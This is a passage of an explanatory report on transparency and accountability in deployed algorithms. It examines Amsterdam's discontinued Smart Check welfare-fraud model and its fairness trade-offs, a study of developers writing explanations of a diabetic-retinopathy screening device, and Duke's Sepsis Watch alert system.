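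The city preferred a fourth measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, which causes a similar conflict. It equals the share of applications that are clean multiplied by the false positive rate, or (1 − p) × FPR. Among non-Dutch applicants, 40% of applications were clean, compared with 53% among Dutch applicants. If the city had brought its measure to exactly 15% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants with clean applications would therefore still have been more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts.

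Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The equation rules out a model that gets every gap down to zero, but several gaps can shrink together. For example, a better model might flag 10% of clean applications and miss 20% of those worth investigating in both groups, with the same base rates as before.

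| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 8.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 0 |

Every gap is smaller, though three remain. Researchers have found the same with real models. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted models' outputs to improve three conflicting measures at once, with little loss of performance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) proves that if people accept a small margin of error, many models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the measures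 often conflicted less than the theorem implies. Some sets of measures do not conflict at all. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, examined six common measures and found 12 combinations that a model can satisfy but that allow no further measure to be added. None of these combinations has more than three measures.

The whack-a-mole comparison still describes Amsterdam's difficulty fairly well, because Smart Check was not very accurate. If the city had equalised its error rates between groups, at 35% for clean applications and 46% for the others, overall accuracy would have stayed about the same, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong would have grown from 6 points to about 12. A city with a weak model has to choose which unfairness to tolerate, and a better model makes this choice less severe, although the city must still decide how large a gap is acceptable.

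### Changing the weight of past cases

The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among past cases labelled worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carry the label. If each labelled non-Western case counts as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25, both groups have 50 labelled cases. Unlabelled cases count as 1.25 in the non-Western group and 0.83 in the Western group, which brings them to 50 in each group as well. Nationality and the label are then no longer linked in the weighted training data, so the model is less likely to rely on features that merely stand in for nationality.

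This worked in the tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal testing. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The developers did not try to correct the difference between men and women.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of large groups could hide unequal treatment of smaller ones. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of Dutch men, 5% of Dutch women, 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for Dutch people, migrants, men and women, so comparing by nationality or sex alone shows no difference. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a formal result from 2018 that shows the same problem.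 Testing more combinations of traits can help, but the groups become smaller and the counts less reliable.

De Zwart also doubted that a city should judge applicants by the past behaviour of other people, an objection that fairer weights would not have resolved. He thought Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

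### The pilot

Accounts of the pilot's dates differ. Pulitzer Center reports a planned start in March 2023. The city gave April to July in its public description of Smart Check, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, and April to August in its later account. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

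The reporters found that Smart Check now flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that should be flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Investigations probably increased because the model overestimated the risk of ordinary applicants, as more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy. If the true share among ordinary applicants was 7%, about the share that caseworkers flagged, the constant in the formula should have been about 2.6 lower, the difference between the log-odds of 50% and 7%. The applicant with the total of 0.30 would then have a total of −2.3 and a probability of about 9%, instead of the 57% the model reported. The score could therefore have been badly wrong even if every curve was right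 and every contribution was accurately explained. As Lighthouse Reports points out, a higher threshold would have largely fixed this.

The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. The published accounts don't give the number of wrong flags, but suppose there were 240 among 800 women and 800 men. A 22% difference would then mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. If the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. But the reporters found reversals for most of the groups they examined, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for all of them.

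The city judged Smart Check more favorably than the journalists did. It reported on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because it draws on counts supplied by the city, whereas the city's own account contains no figures. The journalists also say, though not consistently, that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, there were no human decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

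De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months for testing, but they accepted that they couldn't "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024, after a technical session on how the model worked. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

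### Seeing the model and stopping it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people who can see inside a system may be unable to understand it or hold anyone accountable for it. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. It also puts a heavy burden on individuals to find and interpret information, and it shows a system at only one moment. They recommend looking "across" a system, at the people, institutions and data around the code, instead of only inside it.

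Amsterdam's Participation Council saw more of Smart Check than Eric Loomis saw of COMPAS, but it could only give advice. The model's readable curves did not reveal the bias against non-Dutch applicants. The reweighted model looked fair in testing but behaved differently in the pilot, so a complete description of it in early 2023 would have falsely reassured people.

A good reply to Ananny and Crawford is that people know Smart Check failed only because the city was open about it. The city measured how often both the model and its caseworkers wrongly flagged people in different groups. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over immediately, whereas the journalists had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and the French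 agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the journalists know of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The tests showed that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), itself an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working public systems are still comparatively rare.

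The reply is a convincing argument for openness in general, but a weak one for explainable models. The evidence that mattered was a table of outcomes for each group, which a city can also produce for an opaque model. The Council used the list of variables, which is available for any model that takes its inputs from a form. The curves could have helped a caseworker see why Smart Check had flagged someone, or an applicant contest a flag, but the published accounts don't show how often either happened.

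Someone also had to be answerable for the results. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that there is no algorithmic accountability "without a critical audience". The city council was such an audience for Groot Wassink. He later told its members that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense. The Participation Council had given much the same advice 20 months earlier, but it had no power to impose consequences.

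### What Amsterdam did afterwards

The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said that her group had always thought so, but she did not see this as a reason to automate it. She would have preferred the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients face.

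The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. A second employee checks every decision on an application. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. These could provide data that Smart Check's developers lacked, since past investigations cover only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. A random sample would show how common errors are in each group, and so whether the difference in base rates was real.

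The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024. In March 2025 Bodaar said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." The Algorithm Register has listed Smart Check as out of use since at least September 2025. The entry still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff, but it doesn't mention the pilot's results.

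Amsterdam still uses algorithms in social policy. Since July 2025 it has used one to identify eligible requests for municipal tax relief, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, and an employee makes the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The new tool only handles requests that people have already made, but it is used to help residents rather than to select them for investigation.

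## When 194 developers wrote explanations for nurses and patients

Amsterdam's staff met the Participation Council three times, so they could hear its members' objections. Many developers never meet the people who will use their systems or live with the results, and have to guess what those people need to know. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers guess. They asked 194 people with training in software and machine learning to write explanations of a medical device, and gave them a policy on what to include. European law also leaves firms to work out what a clear explanation looks like, so the results bear on whether such rules will be enough.

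### The device and the assignment

The hypothetical device would screen people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. It would use a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. A cheap device of this kind could do a lot of good, since by various estimates only 25% to 60% of Americans with diabetes get the recommended yearly screening.

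The participants were graduate students on a course about building machine learning products, but 63% had worked as data scientists in a job, internship or research project, and 51% had similar experience as software engineers. The course had given them 160 minutes of lectures on explanation, two readings and an 80-minute lab. This teaching mostly covered post-hoc tools such as LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for a few parts of the input, such as patches of a photograph, that are enough to keep the model's output the same when the rest changes.

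Each developer received a trained neural network and a set of eye photographs, and had about eight hours to write two kinds of web page. One kind gave a global explanation, which describes the device in general (as in a handbook). The other gave an individual explanation, which describes one patient's result (as in a printed handout).

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 participants one of six versions of the policy. The short versions contained one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, under which developers should describe the system in plain language, disclose that it is in use, name whoever is responsible for it and explain its outcomes clearly. The long versions added requirements such as describing the system's limitations, telling people how to report harm, and writing at an eighth-grade level (for readers aged about 13) for anyone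 without training. Each length came with one of two stated purposes, human-AI collaboration or the dignity of individuals, or with no stated purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their marks.

The next semester, all 70 new participants received the list, and this time their marks depended on following it. The assignment also told them to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the handout for patients, whereas the first group had chosen their own readers.

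The researchers checked the explanations against nine of the policy's requirements and separately for four kinds of failure. Two raters independently judged 40 explanations for the four failures and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers knew the field fairly well, having interviewed regulators, medical professionals and patients and attended diabetes conferences over two years. But they did not ask nurses or patients to use the explanations.

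### What the policies changed

The wording of the policy had little effect on what participants wrote. They usually reported the model's accuracy even if their version didn't require it, and rarely named a responsible organisation even though every version in the first experiment required it. They seem to have written what they already knew how to write. The researchers detected no effect from the stated purpose.

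In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a team member's short report on the first experiment, Tjaden (2025) found that policy length had a small effect. Participants given a long policy engaged more with the specific items it listed. However, 58% of those given a short policy claimed that their explanation served the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those given a long one, although only the long versions asked for evidence of this. Tjaden suggests that a long list may obscure the purpose. These figures are based on participants' own claims, and participants often claimed to have met requirements that they plainly hadn't.

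Marking people on compliance had a larger effect. The second group met almost every requirement more often than the first, including those on limitations and on reporting misuse. Even so, only 20% of that group disclosed which personal data the device had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged readers to report problems but gave no address or phone number. The researchers also told the second group whom to write for, which may explain part of the improvement.

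Neither the wording nor the marking got most participants to write in plain language. Across both experiments, only four explanations reached the eighth-grade level, and no participant achieved it in both the handbook and the handout. Almost everyone said writing plainly was difficult. One participant thought that plain language could conflict with the complexity of machine learning, and another objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

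### A row of pixels and a message to a patient

The table shows how often the researchers found each failure. Many explanations failed in more than one way.

| Failure | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not make sense of it | Numbers without labels | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations |
| Readers would need to know machine learning | Highlighted patches of a photograph, with no comment on what they mean | 88% of all explanations |
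| Patients would need to know medicine | "Neovascularization", without a definition | 22% of individual explanations |
| It ignored how people would use the device | No advice on what the patient should do next | 66% of all explanations |

Marking clearly reduced only the last of these, mainly in the handbooks. Participants had to think at least briefly about what happens around the model to satisfy the policy's items on harm and limitations.

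In one of the worst cases, a participant applied SHAP to an eye photograph and printed the values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed a patient's result to "image_embedding_973", one of the numbers the network converts a photograph into. Nobody reading this explanation would know what number 973 stands for, even though it is in a sense technically precise.

Another participant wrote a much better handout. It listed the patient's details and diagnosis, then explained that the scan showed proliferative diabetic retinopathy, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow in the retina and can damage sight. It ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist."

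The message is good partly because it doesn't explain how the network reached its grade. The clinicians the researchers interviewed wanted a handout to give the result, the next step and a contact for questions or doubts. They would have found even most of the better handouts too long, because these taught patients to read the highlighted photograph when leaving it out would have been simpler.

But the message works best for a patient whose result is correct. A patient with a wrong result also needs to know that a program graded the photograph, that it sometimes makes mistakes, and who can check the result. The three sentences quoted as a model are good medical communication, but they contain none of this information, so they would not help anyone contest the result.

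They probably wouldn't pass the reading test either. The researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The message has 41 words in three sentences and about 74 syllables, which gives a grade of 11. Much of the excess comes from words like "proliferative" and "retinopathy". A simpler version might read: "Your eye scan shows a serious eye disease caused by diabetes. New blood vessels are growing where they should not, and you could go blind. Please see an eye doctor as soon as you can." This scores about 4, so a short message could meet the requirement. But it leaves out the name of the disease, which would be useful to the patient when talking to a doctor. A high score is a reasonable warning that a text is difficult, but the formula doesn't measure whether the text contains what a reader needs.

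Nurses, by contrast, have to decide how far to rely on the device. Many participants gave them a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's grades with the correct ones, or Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Suppose the device screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. It flags 180 of these and misses 20, and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy people. A developer might report an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.72. A nurse could do more with other figures from the same table, which show that the device misses one in ten people who have the disease, that about three in ten of those it flags are healthy, and that about one in 37 of those it clears are ill.

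A developer could calculate these figures in a minute without any new analysis, but would first have to realise that the nurse is deciding whether to refer someone to a specialist. The best handbooks presented errors in this way and told nurses when to question the device. Others reported lower accuracy for certain groups of patients without advising nurses to take more care with those patients.

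### Students and working engineers

These results are not a reliable measure of the whole profession. The participants were students doing graded homework, with no doctor to ask. A company selling a medical device would have clinical experts and a regulator to satisfy. The course had also mostly taught tools that highlight parts of the input, which probably explains why 98% of individual explanations in the first experiment included a highlighted photograph, usually made with Anchors. Students taught to write for patients instead would probably have produced different explanations.

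The quality ratings also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who acknowledge that their backgrounds may make them harsher critics than ordinary users. Their raters agreed with one another, which shows that they applied the same standard, but patients might not share it. Still, the reading grades come from a formula, and no patient could use a list of pixel values.

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles. None of the organisations reported formally using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee thought individual engineers might use them for debugging. Explaining recommendations to readers was rarely a priority, because the teams were small and busy with old infrastructure and poor data.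 One engineer recalled that in the first year after launching a recommender, only a student had asked about it, and added, "I'm not sure how many people actually care about it".

That may be a fair judgement about news, where a bad recommendation does the reader little harm, but it would be a poor guide to medicine or credit. Readers may also have asked no questions because they didn't know whom to ask. The interviews suggest that professional experience alone doesn't lead engineers to explain their systems to outsiders. They had more success with colleagues. Three organisations had built dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing and discuss it with the engineers.

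### Why developers explain as they do

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, predicted much of this. They draw on Alan Cooper's argument in *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* that software is badly designed because programmers make the design decisions and design for themselves. They think explainable AI risks the same problem, since "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves". They propose using what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about explanation, and evaluating explanations by studying people more than technology.

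*Explainable AI* rests partly on what its authors call a light scan of the literature, so it was more of a warning than a finding. Tim Miller later reviewed the social science in detail. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarises his review as showing that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social. A patient with a grade of 4 might ask why it was so much worse than last year's, rather than why it was 4. A good answer would pick out one or two of the many causes and depend on what the patient already knew. A highlighted photograph does none of this by itself, since it marks the same patches for the patient, the nurse and the engineer.

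The participants' reflections on the eye device fit this argument well. They saw the problem as one of vocabulary, complaining at length about having to write at an eighth-grade level but rarely mentioning that they didn't know what a nurse or patient would want explained.

However, the argument assumes that developers at least make explanations that work for developers. An experiment in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that even this isn't safe to assume. The researchers recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no background in programming or AI, and asked them to imagine being stranded on another planet. Three robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them.

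In one scene, each robot stands still. The first explains that it has to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second says only, "I will stand still." The third displays five unlabelled numbers, the highest being 2.07. These are Q-values, the program's learned estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The program chooses the move with the highest value, so the numbers show which move it will choose but not why it ranks that move highest. The participants were not told any of this.

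Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." Only a few worked out that each number stood for a move.

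People without AI training preferred the plain announcements to the numbers on every measure except intelligence. The students trusted the numbers because they expected to be able to use them, but some of the people without training took the numbers as a sign of intelligence for the opposite reason. One explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Nobody can randomly assign people to have studied AI, so other differences between students and paid online participants may explain part of the contrast. Ranking cartoon robots is also very different from deciding whether to see a doctor. But if the result holds more widely, neither group's approval is good evidence that an explanation works. Colleagues may tell developers that a SHAP plot looks useful, and patients may be impressed by it because it is obscure. It would be safer to test what people can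 do with an explanation, for example whether a nurse who has read the handbook refers the right patients.

### What builders and users both want

A survey by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, is the best reason to doubt that engineers simply think differently from everyone else. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they questioned 250 people who use generative AI in their work, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 people who work or advise on AI policy. All three groups said accuracy and privacy mattered most to them in using such tools. They differed in emphasis, however. For example, builders cared more than end-users about understanding how a tool works, and end-users cared more about accuracy.

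The researchers then asked each participant how important 13 features were, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, and whether a tool they used had these features.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the features, from 0 to 100 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average share who reported having a feature | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
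| Share who think current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Share who know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Share who know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

All three groups rated the features as about equally important, but builders were much more likely to report having them. Smith and colleagues calculated each group's gap by subtracting availability from importance. They report average gaps of 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers in the text, but 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0 in a figure note. The end-users' gap is roughly twice the builders' in both sets of numbers.

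The gap is a rough measure, because it subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating. It also leaves out everyone who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 respondents could not tell whether their tool had undergone an independent audit. Answers to the simpler question of how well current practice reflects people's needs show the same pattern, which makes the overall result more convincing.

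Developers write model cards to describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. System cards do something similar for a whole AI system. Both are among the industry's main tools for transparency, and anyone can read the published ones, but fewer than a third of end-users had heard of them. End-users who had heard of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

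Smith and colleagues see this as a matter of power, since builders have the most influence over what gets documented and in what form. Their data fit that account but don't establish it. Builders may simply know where to look. For example, 80% of builders and 66% of end-users reported having privacy information, and Smith and colleagues themselves think builders are better at finding and reading the same policies. The two groups may also have been rating different tools, since each person answered about one they used.

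The survey also gave people short scenarios and asked them to choose the three most useful features. For an everyday question, all three groups favoured sources, a plain-language explanation and an indication of the system's confidence. When end-users imagined asking about their health, the share who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders imagined choosing a model for a product, the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. What people want to know therefore seems to depend heavily on what they are trying to do, not only on their profession. An engineer who had been refused a loan would presumably also ask whether the payment record was correct.

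This counts against the idea that developers and affected people have opposed outlooks, but it doesn't show that they always need the same explanation. The survey asked developers about tools they use themselves, which put them in much the same position as the other respondents. It also covered people who had chosen to use AI, not people a city had flagged for investigation. The students who explained the eye device may well have shared their patients' wish for an accurate and safe diagnosis, but they failed to work out what someone without their knowledge would need to act on the result.

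### What training, tools and other disciplines might add

One remedy is to have developers work with people who know the users, the law or the institution. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts on law, technology and design about explaining and contesting decisions by public-sector AI. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to do this, and discussed a French system for detecting welfare fraud from the viewpoints of the agency and of someone the system had flagged.

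The experts used "explainability" both for technical explanation and for something close to justification. One participant said that a technical description cannot show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". A lawyer and an engineer could therefore agree that a system must be explainable but expect different documents. The experts also sometimes used different names for similar things. One did not know the term "contestability" and normally spoke of "redress".

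An expert who had worked across these fields said "the different disciplines are not talking to each other" and described collaboration as "painful". Another found it hard to give enough detail to be useful without overwhelming the others with technicalities. The same person thought lawyers could give designers' proposals more force, because a company that ignores a legal duty may be unable to sell its system. One expert said technical explanations were often missing only because nobody had thought about them at the start.

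The interviews explain believably why such work is hard, but they are weaker evidence of whether it succeeds. Schmude and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts and asked them about collaboration instead of watching teams at work. The newsrooms provide a small example of success. One recommender had paired an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue with one about Holocaust Memorial Day. The engineers had a tool for showing such pairings to editors, who told them why this one might be inappropriate. The engineers could presumably have explained why the program rated the articles as similar, but they needed the editors to tell them that similarity was the wrong basis for pairing them.

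A checklist might help developers who have no such colleagues. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they ask who needs an explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it. It recommends LIME and SHAP for developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations for people such as doctors and patients. This advice would at least have warned the students against giving a patient a SHAP plot. But a counterfactual would not have been much better, since a patient can't act on knowing that a different photograph would have received a lower grade. The paper illustrates its framework with an imagined case, so it is not yet clear how much the framework would improve developers' explanations.

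Nahar and colleagues would rather change how developers learn. They suggest that students visit clinics or interview patients, then write for several kinds of reader, compare the results and revise them. They model this on medical training, where actors play scripted patients so that students can practise explaining a diagnosis. They also suggest using language models to criticise drafts or stand in for users. A language model helped them find 92 mistakes among 868 of their own labels, but they found such models unreliable for another part of the coding, apparently the part that identified the four failures. A developer who relied on one might therefore get poor advice about whether a patient would understand the page, even if it correctly pointed out a missing phone number.

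They did not test any of these proposals. A fair trial could give half of a new class an hour with a nurse before they wrote, then have other nurses use all the handbooks to decide which patients to refer. That would also address the main weakness of the original experiments, because the intended readers would judge the handbooks.

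## Sepsis Watch: introducing an opaque model into a hospital

Sepsis Watch warns emergency department staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It launched at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina in November 2018. The team behind it had more than two years and included nurses and doctors from the start, while the students who explained the eye device had about eight hours and no nurse to consult. The warnings come from a neural network that gives no reasons, and the team made no deliberate effort to explain them.

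### Defining the problem with clinicians

Duke's earlier automatic warning system put pop-up alerts in electronic patient records, more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the alerts. When doctors proposed a new system, they told the developers that detecting sepsis was only part of the problem. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the team, reports that the doctors blamed most treatment failures on missed follow-up. American hospitals have to report how often they complete a set of steps, such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics, within three and six hours. The team therefore designed most of Sepsis Watch to track those steps once a doctor had decided to treat.

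The developers also needed a definition of sepsis, but medicine has no single one, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree about who had it. A group of clinicians chose criteria that a computer could check in the records, in line with the federal reporting rules. Their choice determined which predictions counted as correct, and nobody could judge that choice by inspecting the network.

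The team trained the model on about 32 million data points from Duke's records. Its inputs include a patient's age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given during the visit. Because staff take measurements at irregular times, the original design used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve through scattered measurements and how uncertain the curve is between them. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, took in these estimates hour by hour. It produced a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the patient would meet the sepsis criteria within four hours. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the team launched without the Gaussian process, saving engineering work with little loss of accuracy.

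Some of the model's inputs are actions doctors take, such as ordering antibiotics or a lactate test. Including them improved the predictions, but a high score may partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already has.

The clinicians accepted a model they couldn't interpret because they cared more about avoiding false alarms. They also thought an explanation would change little, since sepsis has many causes and the recommended treatment is largely the same for all of them.

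### The nurse's phone call

The alerts go to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One of them carries a tablet that lists every patient in the emergency department. A patient whose score exceeds 60% appears on a red card, and one who already meets the sepsis criteria appears on a black card. The nurse phones the doctor in charge of each of these patients. If the doctor decides to treat for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to another page and follows the treatment until it is complete. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

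Only about one in five patients above the 60% threshold turned out to have sepsis. If the score were an accurate probability, at least three in five would have. The score could still be a good alarm, but someone had to know that "60%" did not mean a 60% chance. The team set the threshold partly by workload, having agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. A patient who scores just below the threshold may therefore go without a call because of staffing, and an explanation of the network's calculations would not show this.

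On an average day, the neural network rated about seven patients as high risk, and about 14 met the criteria, which were fixed rules that anyone could read. If the nurse called once about each patient, roughly two-thirds of the calls resulted from the rules and only a third from the network.

Doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner on the project, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses came up with a solution that the designers had not planned. They read the patient's record before phoning the doctor, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions.

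The nurse translated the score into a clinical case that a doctor could assess. But the nurse took the reasons for concern from the patient's record and couldn't know whether the network had relied on the same findings. A nurse might mention a fever and low blood pressure when the score had risen mainly because someone had ordered a lactate test. This may not matter much to the doctor, because a fever is a reason to suspect sepsis regardless of how the network used it, and the doctor can check it at the bedside. An engineer looking for a fault in the model would learn little from the call. Sendak and colleagues conclude that the model's outputs don't need to be explainable but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work.

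### What the translation cost

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had studied the system during its development for *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins later described how the system's introduction disrupted working relationships that nurses then had to repair. Nurses were now phoning doctors about patients the nurses had never seen. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, writes that emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the system interfered with their discretion.

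The nurses learned to call when a doctor was likely to be receptive, and sometimes discussed several patients in one call to avoid interrupting the doctor repeatedly. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports the researchers' view that this work was emotionally difficult and harmed the nurses' well-being. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook such work when they credit the people who built the technology.

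Duke estimated its staff time at about 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the groups involved. It found that managers responded to statistics, while doctors and nurses wanted to hear about individual patients. The lead statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff in those weeks. Instead, doctors and nurses who had helped design the system promoted it to their colleagues.

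The team also wrote a one-page label, "Model Facts", with clinicians' help, modelled partly on drug labels. It gives the model's purpose and its results on past patients. On emergency visits from 2018, a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not about 94% of the time; COMPAS scored 0.70 on the same measure. The label warns staff not to use the model as a diagnosis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It states that the model "is not interpretable" and does not provide a rationale for high scores, and it tells staff to stop using the model if its performance deteriorates. The label is written around decisions that staff have to make, unlike most of the students' handbooks, but Sendak and colleagues do not report testing whether it changed any of those decisions.

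Responsibility was unusually clear. Doctors were responsible for diagnoses and the developers for the system, under the motto "You build it, you own it". A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly to hear complaints and approve changes. A separate safety board oversaw the trial, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve. These arrangements come close to accountability in Bovens's sense, at least within the hospital. Patients had no comparable forum, though the team says that an ethics review and the clinicians represented their interests. The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications, which may have reassured doctors but is hard to reconcile with openness.

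### Did patients do better?

Treatment seems to have sped up. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that staff completed the required steps for an average of 28% of patients from 2016 until shortly before the launch, and for 63% in the following months. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* also says compliance with the three-hour steps doubled.

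These figures compare two periods, and much else changed between them. Nurses received new training on sepsis, doctors got regular phone calls about it, and the software tracked unfinished steps. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped by reminding doctors about sepsis, whatever the model contributed. This is a serious possibility, since the fixed criteria probably triggered most of the calls. The hospital could have tested it by having nurses make the same calls without the network's alerts on randomly chosen days.

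The evidence on deaths is weaker. HIMSS, an organisation that rates hospitals' electronic record systems, credits Sepsis Watch with reducing sepsis mortality by 31%, on a promotional page that does not explain how the reduction was measured. A system that finds more cases can lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and nine die. If a new system adds 45 patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 9% to 6.2%, also a drop of 31%.

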